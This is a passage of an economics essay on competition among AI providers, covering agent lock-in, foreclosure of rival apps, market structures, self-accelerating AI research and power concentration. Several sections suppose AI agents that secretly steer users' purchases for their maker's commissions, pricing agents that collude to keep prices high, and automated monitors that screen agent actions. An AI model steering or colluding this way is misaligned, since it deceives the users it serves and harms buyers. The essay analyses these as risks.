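Chips are the most concentrated layer. The cloud is less concentrated but profitable, and many of its customers have made commitments lasting several years. Among model developers, two firms probably earn most of the revenue, but they can overtake each other within a year and have to keep cutting prices. None of these scores measures concentration in agents, because neither firm's total revenue shows how much customers spend on them. Concentration could be considerably higher in agents than in models as a whole, since much of Anthropic's growth came from a single coding agent.

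## Would agents tie customers to one provider or help them switch?

A company that leads in coding agents keeps its lead only while its customers stay. Agents can make it easier to leave other suppliers, for example by comparing internet providers and cancelling a contract with little effort from the user. But an agent also learns how its user works and gets permission to act for her, so it may become hard to replace.

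Suppose the office manager's company could get the same internet connection from a rival provider for $20 a month less. She would need five hours to compare offers, cancel the old contract and set up the new one. At $60 an hour, her time would cost $300, which the savings would cover in 15 months. If an agent cut her time to half an hour, switching would cost $30, leaving aside the agent's fee, and the savings would cover that in a month and a half.

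The agent also limits what the present provider can charge. If the company needs a connection for one more year, the provider can charge up to $25 a month more than its rival without the agent before the company would save money by moving. The agent reduces this premium to $2.50. The company can therefore gain even if it doesn't move, as long as its provider knows that it could.

### What an agent accumulates

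After two years, the manager's agent has contacts, preferences and permissions that a new agent would lack, and someone has connected it to the company's calendar and accounting software.

Suppose each month of use adds $25 to the cost of replacing an agent. If a rival agent is $20 a month cheaper, a company that switches after one year would recover the cost of switching in 15 months, while one that switches after two years would need 30. Waiting to see whether the rival is any good therefore makes it harder to leave. The cost would not rise forever, because some of what an agent learns goes out of date.

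*OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026) lists things that can tie programmers to one provider, including their prompts, project rules, tools, tests and the agent's memory. Copying the files may be easy, but programmers also have to check whether their instructions work as well with a different model.

Permissions are harder to move because other companies have to agree. Major US banks already stop outside agents from moving customers' money. A bank's own agent would not face this restriction, so a customer who wants an agent to handle her savings may have to use her bank's.

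### How an agent could steer purchases

An agent's maker can also earn money from the companies the agent buys from. Suppose a removal firm pays the maker a 5 per cent commission. The agent books that firm for $20,000, although an equally good one would have charged $18,500. The maker earns $1,000, and the customer pays $1,500 more than necessary. The manager sees only that the move stayed within its $60,000 budget. She would have to collect quotes herself to discover the loss, and she had delegated that work to the agent.

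*The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) models an assistant that can send requests either to its maker's own services or to other companies'. The assistant favours its maker's services more when they are more profitable, when customers pay less attention and when its choices are harder to observe. A maker that steers too many requests to itself risks losing customers if they find out, but the risk is smaller if leaving would mean losing two years of the assistant's memory.

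### How a provider could weaken rival agents

Many companies that sell agents buy access to a model from a developer that also sells agents. Anthropic, for example, sells Claude Code and supplies models to competing coding tools. Economists call it foreclosure when a company uses its control over an input to weaken rivals that need it.

In Besanson's main model, one provider sells access to its AI model and has its own application. Other companies build competing applications on the same AI model. The provider first sets each rival's access price and service quality. The rivals then decide whether to enter the market, how much effort to put into their software and what to charge. Customers choose among all the applications.

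The provider can hurt rivals without raising its price. It can answer their requests more slowly, limit how many they send or how much text each request contains, or reserve a feature for its own product. The rivals' customers get a worse agent and may not know why.

Suppose a rival has 1,000 customers and pays the provider $10 a month in access fees for each, while the provider earns $30 a month on each customer of its own agent. If the provider slows its service to the rival, 200 customers leave the rival and 120 of them come to the provider. The provider gains $3,600 a month and loses $2,000 in access fees, so it is $1,600 better off. But if the rival notices and moves to another developer's model, the provider loses all $10,000 in fees and gains nothing. Slowing the service pays on average only if the chance that the rival moves is below about 14 per cent.

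Besanson's condition makes a similar comparison. The provider gives its own application better service than its rivals get if

α × m × s_P × (1 − s_P + s_R) > p × ρ × η / q.

The left side measures the extra profit from making the provider's application better and its rivals' worse. α is the share of an application's quality that depends on the model, m is the provider's profit margin on its own application, s_P is that application's market share, and s_R is the market share of each rival's application. The right side measures the access revenue at stake. p is the price of access, ρ is the chance that a rival enters the market, η is how strongly that chance responds to the quality of service, and q is the quality the rival gets.

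Discrimination is therefore more likely when the provider's own agent is very profitable, access is cheap and rivals have no other provider to turn to. In Besanson's formula, however, each rival pays a fixed fee. Developers usually charge by the token, so they also lose revenue whenever a rival loses a customer, as in the example. This makes discrimination less attractive than it is in the formula.

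Besanson also describes an "open early, closed late" strategy, in which a provider treats rivals well until they have built their products around its model, then makes the service worse. Suppose a rival could earn $500,000 next year with a different model but would have to spend $300,000 to switch. The provider can reduce the rival's earnings to $200,000 before leaving becomes worthwhile. A company that foresees this may never enter the market.

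A provider can also withhold its best model. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 12 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, and Besanson estimates that this excluded about 95 per cent of its paying customers. Rivals may learn to match a faster service, but they cannot obtain the withheld model until its developer releases it. The developer may have a good safety reason for withholding it. Besanson notes that Anthropic explained the restriction, included competitors such as Google and Microsoft among the partners, and committed to a wider release once safeguards allowed it.

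Six predictions follow from Besanson's analysis:

- Providers that own more applications give outside customers worse service compared with their own applications.
- Assistants favour their makers' services more when outsiders cannot see how they choose.
- The gap in service widens after customers have become dependent.
- The harm is greatest where an application's quality depends most on the model.
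- Where a provider reserves its best model for partners, customers' capabilities fall into two distinct groups.
- Gaps due to withheld models last longer than gaps due to slower service.

Researchers could test whether a provider favours its own product by sending identical requests through that product and through the provider's API at the same times over several months. As of April 2026, Besanson knew of no such systematic measurements and of no public evidence that Anthropic favoured Claude Code.

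Service can also get worse without the provider intending it. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, developers complained that Opus 4.6 had got worse, and some suspected that Anthropic had moved computing power to newer models. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. To customers, a shortage of computing power would look much the same as an attempt to weaken rivals.

Besanson also estimates the gap in service quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, at 0.27 for Google and 0.20 for OpenAI. The published inputs cannot produce these figures. With Google's α of 0.8, margin of 0.4 and 20 rivals, the left side of the condition is at most about 0.08. The gap should equal the left side minus the right side, but the remaining inputs make that negative, which would mean Google serves its rivals better than itself. The argument about incentives does not depend on these estimates, but they are poor evidence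 that Google and OpenAI pose the greatest risk.

A larger limitation is that the model has only one provider. In the figures Besanson cites, Anthropic has 32 per cent of business API use, OpenAI 25 per cent and Google 20 per cent. Many companies also use software that can send a request to any of several AI models, which makes it easier to leave a provider that treats them badly. Besanson accepts this and expects foreclosure to matter most for products that rely on one AI model's particular features.

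### OpenAI's dispute with Cursor

On 14 August 2026, SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of the coding tool Cursor. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* announced that OpenAI would stop supplying Cursor with its models. OpenAI proposed to end access on 12 November, after the longest notice its contract allowed, and said Cursor would get no new models in the meantime.

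OpenAI said it could not trust SpaceX to follow OpenAI's terms of service. It said that Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) explains that xAI had trained its own models on OpenAI's output. OpenAI therefore had reason to fear that Cursor's new owner would copy its models. It also had a commercial motive, because its own coding agent, Codex, competes with Cursor. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much each motive mattered.

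Cursor did not depend much on OpenAI. International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reports that Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI's models served only about 5 per cent of user traffic. He also said he had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure". Anthropic promised to keep increasing the computing power for Claude in Cursor. Programmers could also have kept using OpenAI's models by paying OpenAI directly, though Popular AI points out that this would not have replaced the features that rely on Cursor's own access.

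OpenAI extended Cursor's access when the 12 November cutoff date came, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had by then renamed the tool Grok Build, after xAI's Grok models. Grok Build now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, according to Constantin's *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (2026). The agreement strengthens the protections on how SpaceX may use OpenAI's models and their output. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the companies did not disclose the financial terms.

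OpenAI has not explained why it changed its mind, as Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* notes. It repeats two guesses from TechCrunch. OpenAI may have wanted the revenue before going public, and SpaceX may hope to rent data centres to OpenAI, as it does to Anthropic. Neither company has confirmed either guess.

The dispute is weak evidence for Besanson's model. OpenAI openly threatened not to supply a competitor, rather than quietly slowing its service, and never carried out the threat. It also had little to gain from foreclosure, since most of Cursor's traffic already went to other models. A coding agent that ran entirely on OpenAI's models would have been much more vulnerable.

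Similar disputes have involved other developers. *Access Revoked*, from the newsletter AI Central, reports that Anthropic restricted the coding tool Windsurf's access to Claude in June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf. Two months later, Anthropic ended OpenAI's API access after finding that OpenAI's staff had used Claude for internal tests. A company that sells agents therefore risks losing access to some rival models if it joins one of the developers, so it has a reason to stay independent if it wants to offer each developer's best model.

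Cursor let customers change models without changing the rest of their work, and it did not previously belong to a major model developer. SpaceX says it will keep supporting other companies' models, but it now has a reason to direct Cursor's users towards Grok.

### When search and negotiation become cheap

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect agents to make markets much easier to use. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that transaction costs are central to how people organise economic activity. These are the costs of finding prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that the other side keeps to them. An agent could do all of this cheaply. The argument is mostly theoretical, and one of the five authors works for Amazon, which has a large stake in how agents shop.

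Shahidi and colleagues observe that people want agents for their results rather than for the experience of using them. Some will use an agent because it decides better than they do, and others will accept a similar or even slightly worse decision because it saves them so much effort. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to spread first in markets such as housing and recruitment, where people already pay human agents or rely on platforms to find a match.

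An agent still has to know what its user wants. A person selling a house mostly cares about price and speed, while a buyer may care about schools, noise, light and dozens of other things she has never put into words. An agent is therefore more likely to find a seller a good buyer than to find a buyer a good house. For the same reason, agents may be able to help people switch to a cheaper internet provider before they can help them choose a new accountant.

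Agents can also work on a task for longer than people. An agent could hold many negotiations at once, or start negotiating in January 2026 for a rental in the summer of 2027. Companies that profit from customers' mistakes, such as phone companies whose customers choose unsuitable contracts, would lose some of that income.

Software costs almost nothing to copy, which should keep agents cheap. Prices could stay high if more computing power gets better results, because a customer might pay a lot for a stronger agent when buying a house. Shahidi and colleagues also suggest that makers may give agents away and earn money from advertising, or bundle them with phones and deliveries. Makers would then have a reason to steer users. If only companies that train their own models can make good agents, the supply of agents will be about as concentrated as the supply of models.

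Easier search can also cause congestion. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of job seekers who use AI to send many more applications, each with its own cover letter. An applicant may gain by sending more, but employers have to read them all and may find it harder to pick the right person.

The same could happen to removal firms. Suppose each customer asks four firms for a quote, and each quote takes half an hour of an employee's time, which costs $30. A firm wins one job in four, so it spends $120 on quotes for each job it wins. If agents ask 40 firms instead, the cost rises to $1,200 a job, and customers will pay much of it. The firms could automate their quotes, charge for them or reject requests from unknown agents. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, already lets their owners charge automated visitors for access.

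Sellers can also make prices harder to compare. Shahidi and colleagues recall that many economists expected the internet to remove price differences between sellers, but it largely did not. A company dealing with agents could offer each customer a different bundle, or write its product pages to influence the agents. In the internet example, a $200 cancellation fee would raise the cost of switching with an agent from $30 to $230, so switching would again take almost a year to pay off.

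### Closed and open markets for agents

Congestion and fraud give businesses a reason to accept only agents they can identify. One solution is a closed market, similar to an app store. A large company supplies customers with an agent, decides which businesses the agent can contact and may charge those businesses for access. The company can keep out fraudsters, publish ratings and compensate customers for an agent's mistakes. In March 2025, Meta began offering free agents to businesses on Facebook and Instagram, but only users of its platforms could reach them.

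Customers in a closed market don't have to decide whom to trust, but the market's owner can favour its partners and charge high fees. Closed markets can also keep one person's agents from working together. If her work agent and her private agent belong to different closed systems, they may be unable to arrange a trip that combines a meeting with a holiday.

In an open market, any agent could contact any other, much as any browser can open any website. Customers could reach more sellers, and a new seller would not need a platform's permission. A travel site could still earn money by settling disputes or selling insurance, but it would have to keep its fees low because customers could easily leave.

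Open markets need common protocols, which are rules for how systems communicate. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects AI systems to outside software and data, and Google's Agent2Agent Protocol lets agents communicate with one another. Agents also need reliable ways to find, identify and pay one another. But a company, such as a bank, could use these protocols and still refuse instructions from outside agents, unless the law required it to accept them.

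### Who owns the agent?

Shahidi and colleagues distinguish between agents that customers bring and "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform provides for its visitors as a bowling alley provides shoes. A shopper could bring one agent to both Amazon and Walmart, or use each shop's own agent.

A shop's agent is easy to start using and may work better in that shop than an outside agent, because it has the shop's data and can use features that outsiders cannot. But it may not consider a cheaper product elsewhere. A customer's own agent can compare shops, carry her preferences between them and keep her private information from them. It can also advise her to buy nothing, which a shop has little reason to let its agent do.

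These are good reasons to prefer an agent that answers to its user, but the arrangement has drawbacks. The user has to set the agent up and may have to pay for it. Platforms can also restrict its access, and some of their objections to outside agents are reasonable. These agents use a platform's data and computers without helping to pay for them, and platforms that sell advertising lose some revenue when software does the browsing.

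Most people will get their agent from a developer such as OpenAI or Google rather than build one, and that developer may have its own partners and products to promote. An agent could help its user switch shops and still make her dependent on the developer.

The table applies this to the internet contract. The assumed cost of replacing the agent after two years is $600 if its memory stays with the maker, but $60, for one hour of checking, if the company can take the memory with it. In both cases, moving saves $20 a month.

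| Agent | Cost of changing internet provider | Pays off after | Cost of replacing the agent | Pays off after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $300 | 15 months | – | – |
| Supplied by the internet provider, with no help to leave | $300 | 15 months | – | – |
| Independent, memory stays with its maker | $30 | 1.5 months | $600 | 30 months |
| Independent, memory moves with the customer | $30 | 1.5 months | $60 | 3 months |

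If the maker keeps the agent's memory, it could charge up to $25 a month more than a rival over the next two years before the company had reason to switch. That is more than the $20 a month the agent saves on internet access, although the agent may also save money on other contracts. If the company could take the memory to a rival, the maker could charge only $2.50 a month more.

Portable memory would therefore do the most to keep the market for agents competitive, while open protocols and independent ownership would do more for competition among the companies that agents buy from. A business can make some of its agent's memory portable without waiting for the agent's maker. It can keep records of suppliers and preferences in its own files, hold its own passwords and occasionally test its tasks on a second model. Testing takes time, which a large company can spread over many tasks, but an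 individual may not find out how much her agent has stored until she tries to switch.

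## What market structures could follow as capabilities rise?

An agent's portable memory helps its user only if another provider sells a good enough replacement. Better models could increase the number of such providers, or put one so far ahead that nobody wants to leave it. The table lists five possible market structures, several of which could exist at once. For example, translation might sell at close to cost while a single developer led in agents that do research.

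| Structure | What would have to hold | Early sign | Does it need general agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-identical models sold at close to cost | Free models stay close behind, and customers notice little difference among the best | Prices of the newest models collapse soon after release | No. Services are enough |
| A lasting group of a few providers | Customers keep paying for quality, and no lead keeps growing | The same few developers keep overtaking one another for years | No. Services are enough |
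| One leader that pulls away | The leader's models speed up its research by more than rivals can make up through imitation | The lead, in months, grows over several releases in a row | No, but it probably needs agents that do research |
| Many specialised models behind a routing service | Specialists beat general models at their own tasks, and software can tell which one to use | Specialists' share of spending rises | No. It suits services best |
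| Providers that keep their best models and enter other industries | Using a model earns more than selling access to it | Developers use models for longer before release and sell more finished products | Not for one industry, but they would help in many |

### Near-identical models at close to cost

If customers can't tell the leading models apart, they have reason to choose the cheapest, and prices fall towards the cost of running a model. Grogan already considers models a commodity and stresses that the methods behind DeepSeek's low costs are public. DeepSeek-V3, for example, uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token.

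He also sees diminishing returns to training. GPT-4 cost well over ten times as much to train as GPT-3, but he says it raised the score on a broad test of knowledge only from about 70 to 86.4 per cent. The 70 per cent score is from GPT-3.5, a later model. GPT-3 scored about 44 per cent, so the improvement was much larger than he suggests.

Users' votes are better evidence for his view. Stanford HAI (2026) reports ratings from Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. In March 2026, Anthropic led with 1,503 points, and OpenAI was fourth with 1,481. Korinek and Vipra give the formula for the chance that a model with a lead of Δ points wins a vote:

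1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400)).

A model with a 22-point lead would win about 53 per cent of head-to-head votes, an advantage few customers would notice. DeepSeek's best model is 79 points behind Anthropic's but would still win 39 per cent of the votes between them.

The trend is less favourable to Grogan. According to Stanford HAI, the best closed model's lead over the best open-weight one grew from 0.5 per cent in August 2024 to 3.3 per cent in March 2026. Votes on single answers are also weak evidence about jobs with hundreds of steps, where a small difference in reliability can decide whether the job succeeds. This structure is therefore more likely if customers mostly want bounded services rather than agents for long jobs.

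Someone would still have to pay for training. Based on Grogan's argument, governments might, since a government that holds a model's weights can run the model without depending on a supplier's policies or finances.

### A lasting group of a few

Sutton's theory suggests a second structure, in which developers spend more on quality as the market grows and only a few can break even. Those few may still compete hard. Korinek and Vipra counted seven updates to GPT-4 in less than 20 months, during which the cost of producing a given amount of output fell by 92 per cent. OpenAI repeatedly released an update shortly after a rival had taken first place. Such a group can last only if a developer that falls behind can raise enough money to try again.

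Firms might compete less if they let AI agents set their prices. Hadfield and Koh describe laboratory and real-market studies in which independent pricing algorithms settled on prices above the competitive level. One explanation is that the algorithms stop experimenting too early to learn that a lower price would be more profitable.

The same problem could spread to industries that buy AI. Suppose four removal firms use pricing agents from one provider. If those agents keep the price of a move high, the firms will pay more for the agents, so the provider has a reason to design them to keep prices high. Hadfield and Koh call this "backdoor collusion". It would require only that the agents have a narrow goal and that one provider supply most of an industry.

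### One leader that pulls away

A lead grows if the leader's models speed up its research by more than its rivals' models speed up theirs. Suppose one firm is four months ahead. Its models make its research 1.5 times as fast as it would be without them, while its rival's models make the rival's research 1.3 times as fast. In a year, the leader makes 18 months of ordinary progress, meaning progress at the unaided pace, and the rival makes 15.6. The lead is now

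4 + 18 − 15.6 = 6.4 months of ordinary progress.

At these speeds, the lead grows by 2.4 months every year. But the rival may also copy the leader's methods, hire its staff or train on its models' answers. The next table shows how the lead changes if the rival closes a fixed share of the gap at the end of each year.

| Share of the gap recovered each year | Lead after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Eventually |
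|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 months | 8.8 | 11.2 | Grows without limit |
| 25% | 4.8 | 5.4 | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| 37.5% | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 50% | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

If rivals regularly imitate the leader at all, a constant speed advantage gives it only a limited lead. To keep pulling away, the leader needs a growing speed advantage or enough secrecy to stop the imitation.

Delays also matter more when all developers speed up. If they all worked ten times as fast, a rival four months behind would be missing 40 months of progress at the old pace. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that rapid acceleration could turn small gaps in technical skill into large gaps in capability and power.

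### Could AI research keep speeding itself up?

Cunningham and colleagues work out when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in staff or computing power. In their model, researchers and AI systems improve algorithms, better algorithms produce more capable models, and those models help with the next improvements. Progress accelerates by itself if

r × e × c > 1,

where r is the return to research, e is how much a better model adds to research effort and c is how much better algorithms improve a model.

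They put r at about 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate c at 6.5, which means doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. So e must be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15; that is, each extra point on the index must make research at least 15 per cent more productive.

At that threshold, a one-point gain leads to enough extra research to gain another full point. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure has been about 9 per cent since developers released coding agents. At that rate, a one-point gain leads to roughly 0.6 of a point more, then a third of a point, and the effect fades.

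The figure of 9 per cent per point comes from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues spread this gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, and consider it very likely too high. METR (2026) criticised the sample size and framing of a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about overall risk.

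Anthropic gave a lower estimate in its next risk report. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August the company believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Even a doubling over 16 points would be a gain of only 4.4 per cent per point.

An average could hide a recent change, though. If all of the doubling in research productivity had happened during the last four points, the recent gain would be 19 per cent per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the figure has been rising. In a METR note (2026), two of them call their estimates very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

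### What the developers' own measures show

Anthropic and OpenAI publish more about how much they use AI in research than about how much it speeds them up. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes an index that Anthropic introduced in September. By August, Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervised. Claude led or collaborated closely with people in more than 90 per cent of the work, but it did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

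These shares do not translate directly into speed. If the 26 per cent that Claude led took no time at all and nothing else changed, Amdahl's law implies that research would be 1.35 times as fast. It would be faster still if Claude also saved time on the work it shared with people.

AI can greatly increase the amount of code written without speeding up research as much. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its software in May. Cunningham and colleagues cite an eightfold rise since 2024 in the lines of code each engineer merges per day. Yet research as a whole was less than twice as fast. One reason is that people still have to review the code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this review has become the bottleneck.

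Senior researchers also decide which problems are worth working on, and Claude may be improving at research decisions too. In an Anthropic test that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 per cent of the time, while Claude models released in 2025 did so half the time.

At OpenAI, the share of research computing used to run coding models grew a hundredfold in six months, according to a July announcement quoted by Cunningham and colleagues. A chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. These figures suggest that researchers find the agents useful, but they don't measure how much sooner the next model will arrive.

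### What could keep a lead from growing

A test by METR gives a less favourable picture of what agents can do alone. The Decoder reports that METR asked six AI models to speed up the training of a small language model. People had already made the training 33 times as fast in 82 steps, and METR estimated that each further 1 per cent increase in speed would cost about $2,500 in human labour. The AI models had budgets of up to $10,000 each but made only small contributions.

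*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps pick apples. A robot that can reach only the low branches saves a lot of work at first but then leaves the rest to people. A leader with better agents might therefore use up its easy improvements sooner, and a rival could find the same ones a few months later.

Some improvements also have a ceiling. If a program already uses a chip at half its maximum efficiency, better engineering can at most double its speed. Other ideas need experiments, which require computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on final training runs. A developer with many good ideas may have to wait for chips to test them.

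Revenue can relieve a shortage of chips. A better model brings in more customers, and their payments buy chips for the next model. This loop is slower than automated research, but it already operates and could run on sales of services alone.

Safety problems can also interrupt a leading AI company's progress. Ghaffary reports that OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face attack (*Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). Rivals that keep working can catch up during such a pause. According to The Next Web, Anthropic similarly argues against pausing alone because it expects that doing so would mainly change who leads.

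Any runaway lead may also be limited to some kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely in tasks that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, than in messier work. One developer could then be far ahead in coding agents while several developers sold equally good agents for organizing office moves.

For now, the top of the Epoch index changes often, which fits a group of close rivals better than one company far ahead. But a company could pull ahead without building a general agent. It could automate research with many bounded agents that each design, run or check an experiment, much as Drexler expected.

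### Many specialised models behind a router

*Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) argues for a market in which thousands of specialised models compete. Judge models would score the others on qualities such as factual accuracy, legality and bias. A router would then send each request to the most suitable model, based on those scores and the user's preferences. It could choose a model in advance, or try several and return the best answer.

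One argument for specialised models is that they are easier to test and repair, because each handles a narrower range of requests. Repairing a general model's legal answers might make its medical ones worse. Small developers could also find customers without building a product that does everything.

Routing simple requests to specialised models can save a lot of money. Suppose a company has 80 simple requests and 20 hard ones. A large general model costs 10 cents per request, so using it for all 100 costs $10. If a router costs half a cent per request and sends the simple ones to specialised models that cost 1 cent per request, the total is $3.30. Even if the large model redoes a tenth of the simple requests, the total is $4.10.

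Quirke and colleagues also appeal to comparative advantage, the economic principle that everyone should specialise in what they do relatively best. The principle applies to people because an hour spent on one task is lost to another. A developer can run as many copies of a general model as its chips allow, so the principle applies less to AI unless computing power is scarce. If a general model is better at law than the legal specialist, a lower price is the only reason to route legal work to the specialist.

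Most of the ten authors work for Martian, a company that develops model routers, so they stand to benefit from this future. They acknowledge that users prefer a single interface for everything. A provider of general models could offer that interface and route requests among its own large and small models.

Routing works best for separate requests. An agent halfway through organizing an office move has a long record of quotes, bookings and promises, and each new model would need to read the relevant part before taking over. Routing therefore resembles Drexler's comprehensive services more than a market for general agents.

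Routing could also leave one firm with considerable power. If most customers used the same router, its owner could decide which specialists received any business, even if there were a thousand developers. Judges independent of the router's owner would make favouritism easier to notice.

### Providers that keep their best models

A developer can earn money from a model without selling access to it, or it can sell access but reserve some capabilities for selected users. In September 2026, OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI did this for safety, since Astra was the first of its models that it rated at the "Critical" level of cyber risk, but customers who buy the same model still do not all get the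 same capabilities.

In October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) presented 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by a model the company had not released. Many include proofs that a computer can check, but OpenAI warns that some of the others could contain errors. Although anyone could read the results, only OpenAI could use the model to produce more.

OpenAI gave these results away. A developer with a model that was equally good at finding drugs or designing chips might prefer to keep both the model and the results. Its customers would then buy the drug or chip instead of access to the model.

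This strategy makes sense when access is hard to price. Suppose drafting a will and drafting a party invitation use the same number of tokens, but the model saves a customer $450 on the will and $1 on the invitation. At a single price per token, the developer can charge at most $1 for each, or charge more and lose the invitation sales. If it sells wills itself, it can charge nearly $450 for each one and still sell tokens cheaply to everyone else. But it must then stop its customers from using those cheap tokens to sell wills, which gives it a reason to keep the best legal model for itself.

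Competition limits how much a developer can earn by keeping a model to itself. If a rival sells access to an equally good legal model, other firms can use it to offer wills for much less. Keeping a model is therefore most profitable for a developer with a lead, so this structure could develop from the previous one.

AI developers may already routinely use new models privately for a short time before releasing them. OpenAI researchers' spending rose steeply in late July, and Willison guesses that the rise began when they got access to the model later released as Astra. If so, they had it more than a month before the first customers did. That head start is a small advantage while each new model is only slightly better than the last, but it would become a large advantage if research sped up a lot.

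### How large could a company of agents grow?

To enter many industries, a firm needs a good model and a way to coordinate a large organisation. Economists give the difficulty of coordination as one reason why one big firm doesn't produce everything. Managers can pass on only part of what they know, and employees may follow their own interests. Hadfield and Koh expect these limits could be weaker for AI agents, which can exchange information almost instantly. A firm can also copy an improvement to all its agents at once.

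Agents could take a firm into new industries in two ways. Skills learned in one industry may transfer to another, and cheaper coordination may let one firm manage many more skills. In a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh (2023), falling costs of organisation suddenly turn an economy of many specialised firms into one with a few large firms that operate across industries.

A simplified example shows why the change could be sudden. Suppose 100 pairs of firms would each gain $10 million a year by merging, but coordinating each merged firm would cost $12 million a year. If agents reduce that cost to $11 million, merging still loses money, but at $9 million all 100 pairs have a reason to merge. Real firms' gains and costs vary more, which would spread the mergers out.

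Agents could also limit firms' growth by making it cheaper for separate firms to deal with each other. Shahidi and colleagues describe agents that could find suppliers, negotiate and check contracts at little cost. With such agents, a company might buy a service instead of merging with its supplier. Whether firms grow depends on whether agents reduce coordination costs more inside firms or between them. Large firms of agents would also have weaknesses. Hadfield and Koh note that people may find opaque agents hard to control, and that copies of one agent can all make the same mistake.

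Anthropic offers an early look at such a firm. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint. An earlier Hyperdimensional blog post, *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, predicted that the workforces of leading developers, counting agents, would grow to tens and then hundreds of thousands.

Software does most of the supervision. One system checks every action before an agent takes it and blocks about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see only about 50 of the most serious cases. Coordinating many agents may therefore require few managers, provided the software catches the problems that matter.

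The number of employees could become a poor guide to a company's size. The Decoder reports that in one of Anthropic's scenarios, companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. People still set the direction in that scenario, so bounded agents would be enough. General agents would matter more to a company that entered industries faster than its managers could learn about them.

### Who gains, and who gains power?

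Concentration among AI providers affects who receives the savings from AI. Suppose a company pays a bookkeeper $60,000 a year, and an AI system could do the job with $2,000 of computing. If many providers sell such a system at close to cost, the company saves about $58,000, and its own competitors may force it to pass some of that on to customers. A single provider could charge almost $60,000 and keep the savings for its shareholders. The bookkeeper may lose the job in both cases, since competition among providers would lower prices but would not protect the wages of people whose work AI can do.

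In the structure with many specialists, the router's owner could take part of the savings. Where models sell at cost, owners of scarce chips or data centres could do the same. So buyers may not keep the gains even if the HHI among model developers is low.

The size of the market for foundation models depends on how capable AI becomes. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that generative AI was a $3 billion market in 2023, in a world economy of about $100 trillion. If AI could do any cognitive work, and any physical work with the right machines, the market for foundation models would in effect be the whole economy. Korinek and Vipra think AI's market structure will matter little in economic history if AI adds as little to growth as Acemoglu estimates.

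In the first case, they expect market concentration to turn into an unprecedented concentration of social and political power. Dependence is one way this could happen. A government that relied on one provider to collect taxes and defend its networks would find it hard to regulate that provider or refuse its terms.

Powerful people would also need less cooperation from others. A company or government that employs 100,000 people relies on them to carry out its orders, and they can refuse, resign or tell the public. If 100 people and their agents could do the same work, far fewer people could object. The Decoder reports that Anthropic itself warns of authoritarian surveillance and tailored manipulation in this scenario. Neither requires a general agent, since reading a message for signs of dissent is a bounded task.

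A rapid acceleration would add to the danger. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laws and democratic procedures could fall behind it, and that political elites could use a temporary rise in their power to capture institutions.

Governments can also use their power against providers. In February 2026, the US government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and excluded it from government contracts, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court in March. Grogan sees the designation as part of a shift towards government control of AI. He predicts a permanent split between commercial AI and a classified track for national security, whose capabilities the public could not see or measure. That secrecy makes his prediction hard to test. If he is right, government control would move power from companies to the state without spreading it more widely.

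Market shares would show little of this. A classified government model, or a developer's best model kept for its own use, has no sales and so would add nothing to the HHI.

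## How could law and policy change the number of providers?

A government can keep an AI model of its own, and it can also change how many private firms supply them. It can block mergers, open up closed platforms, pay for computing or set prices. Few of these measures make a model cheaper to train, which limits how many firms they can add.

### Merger control and Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

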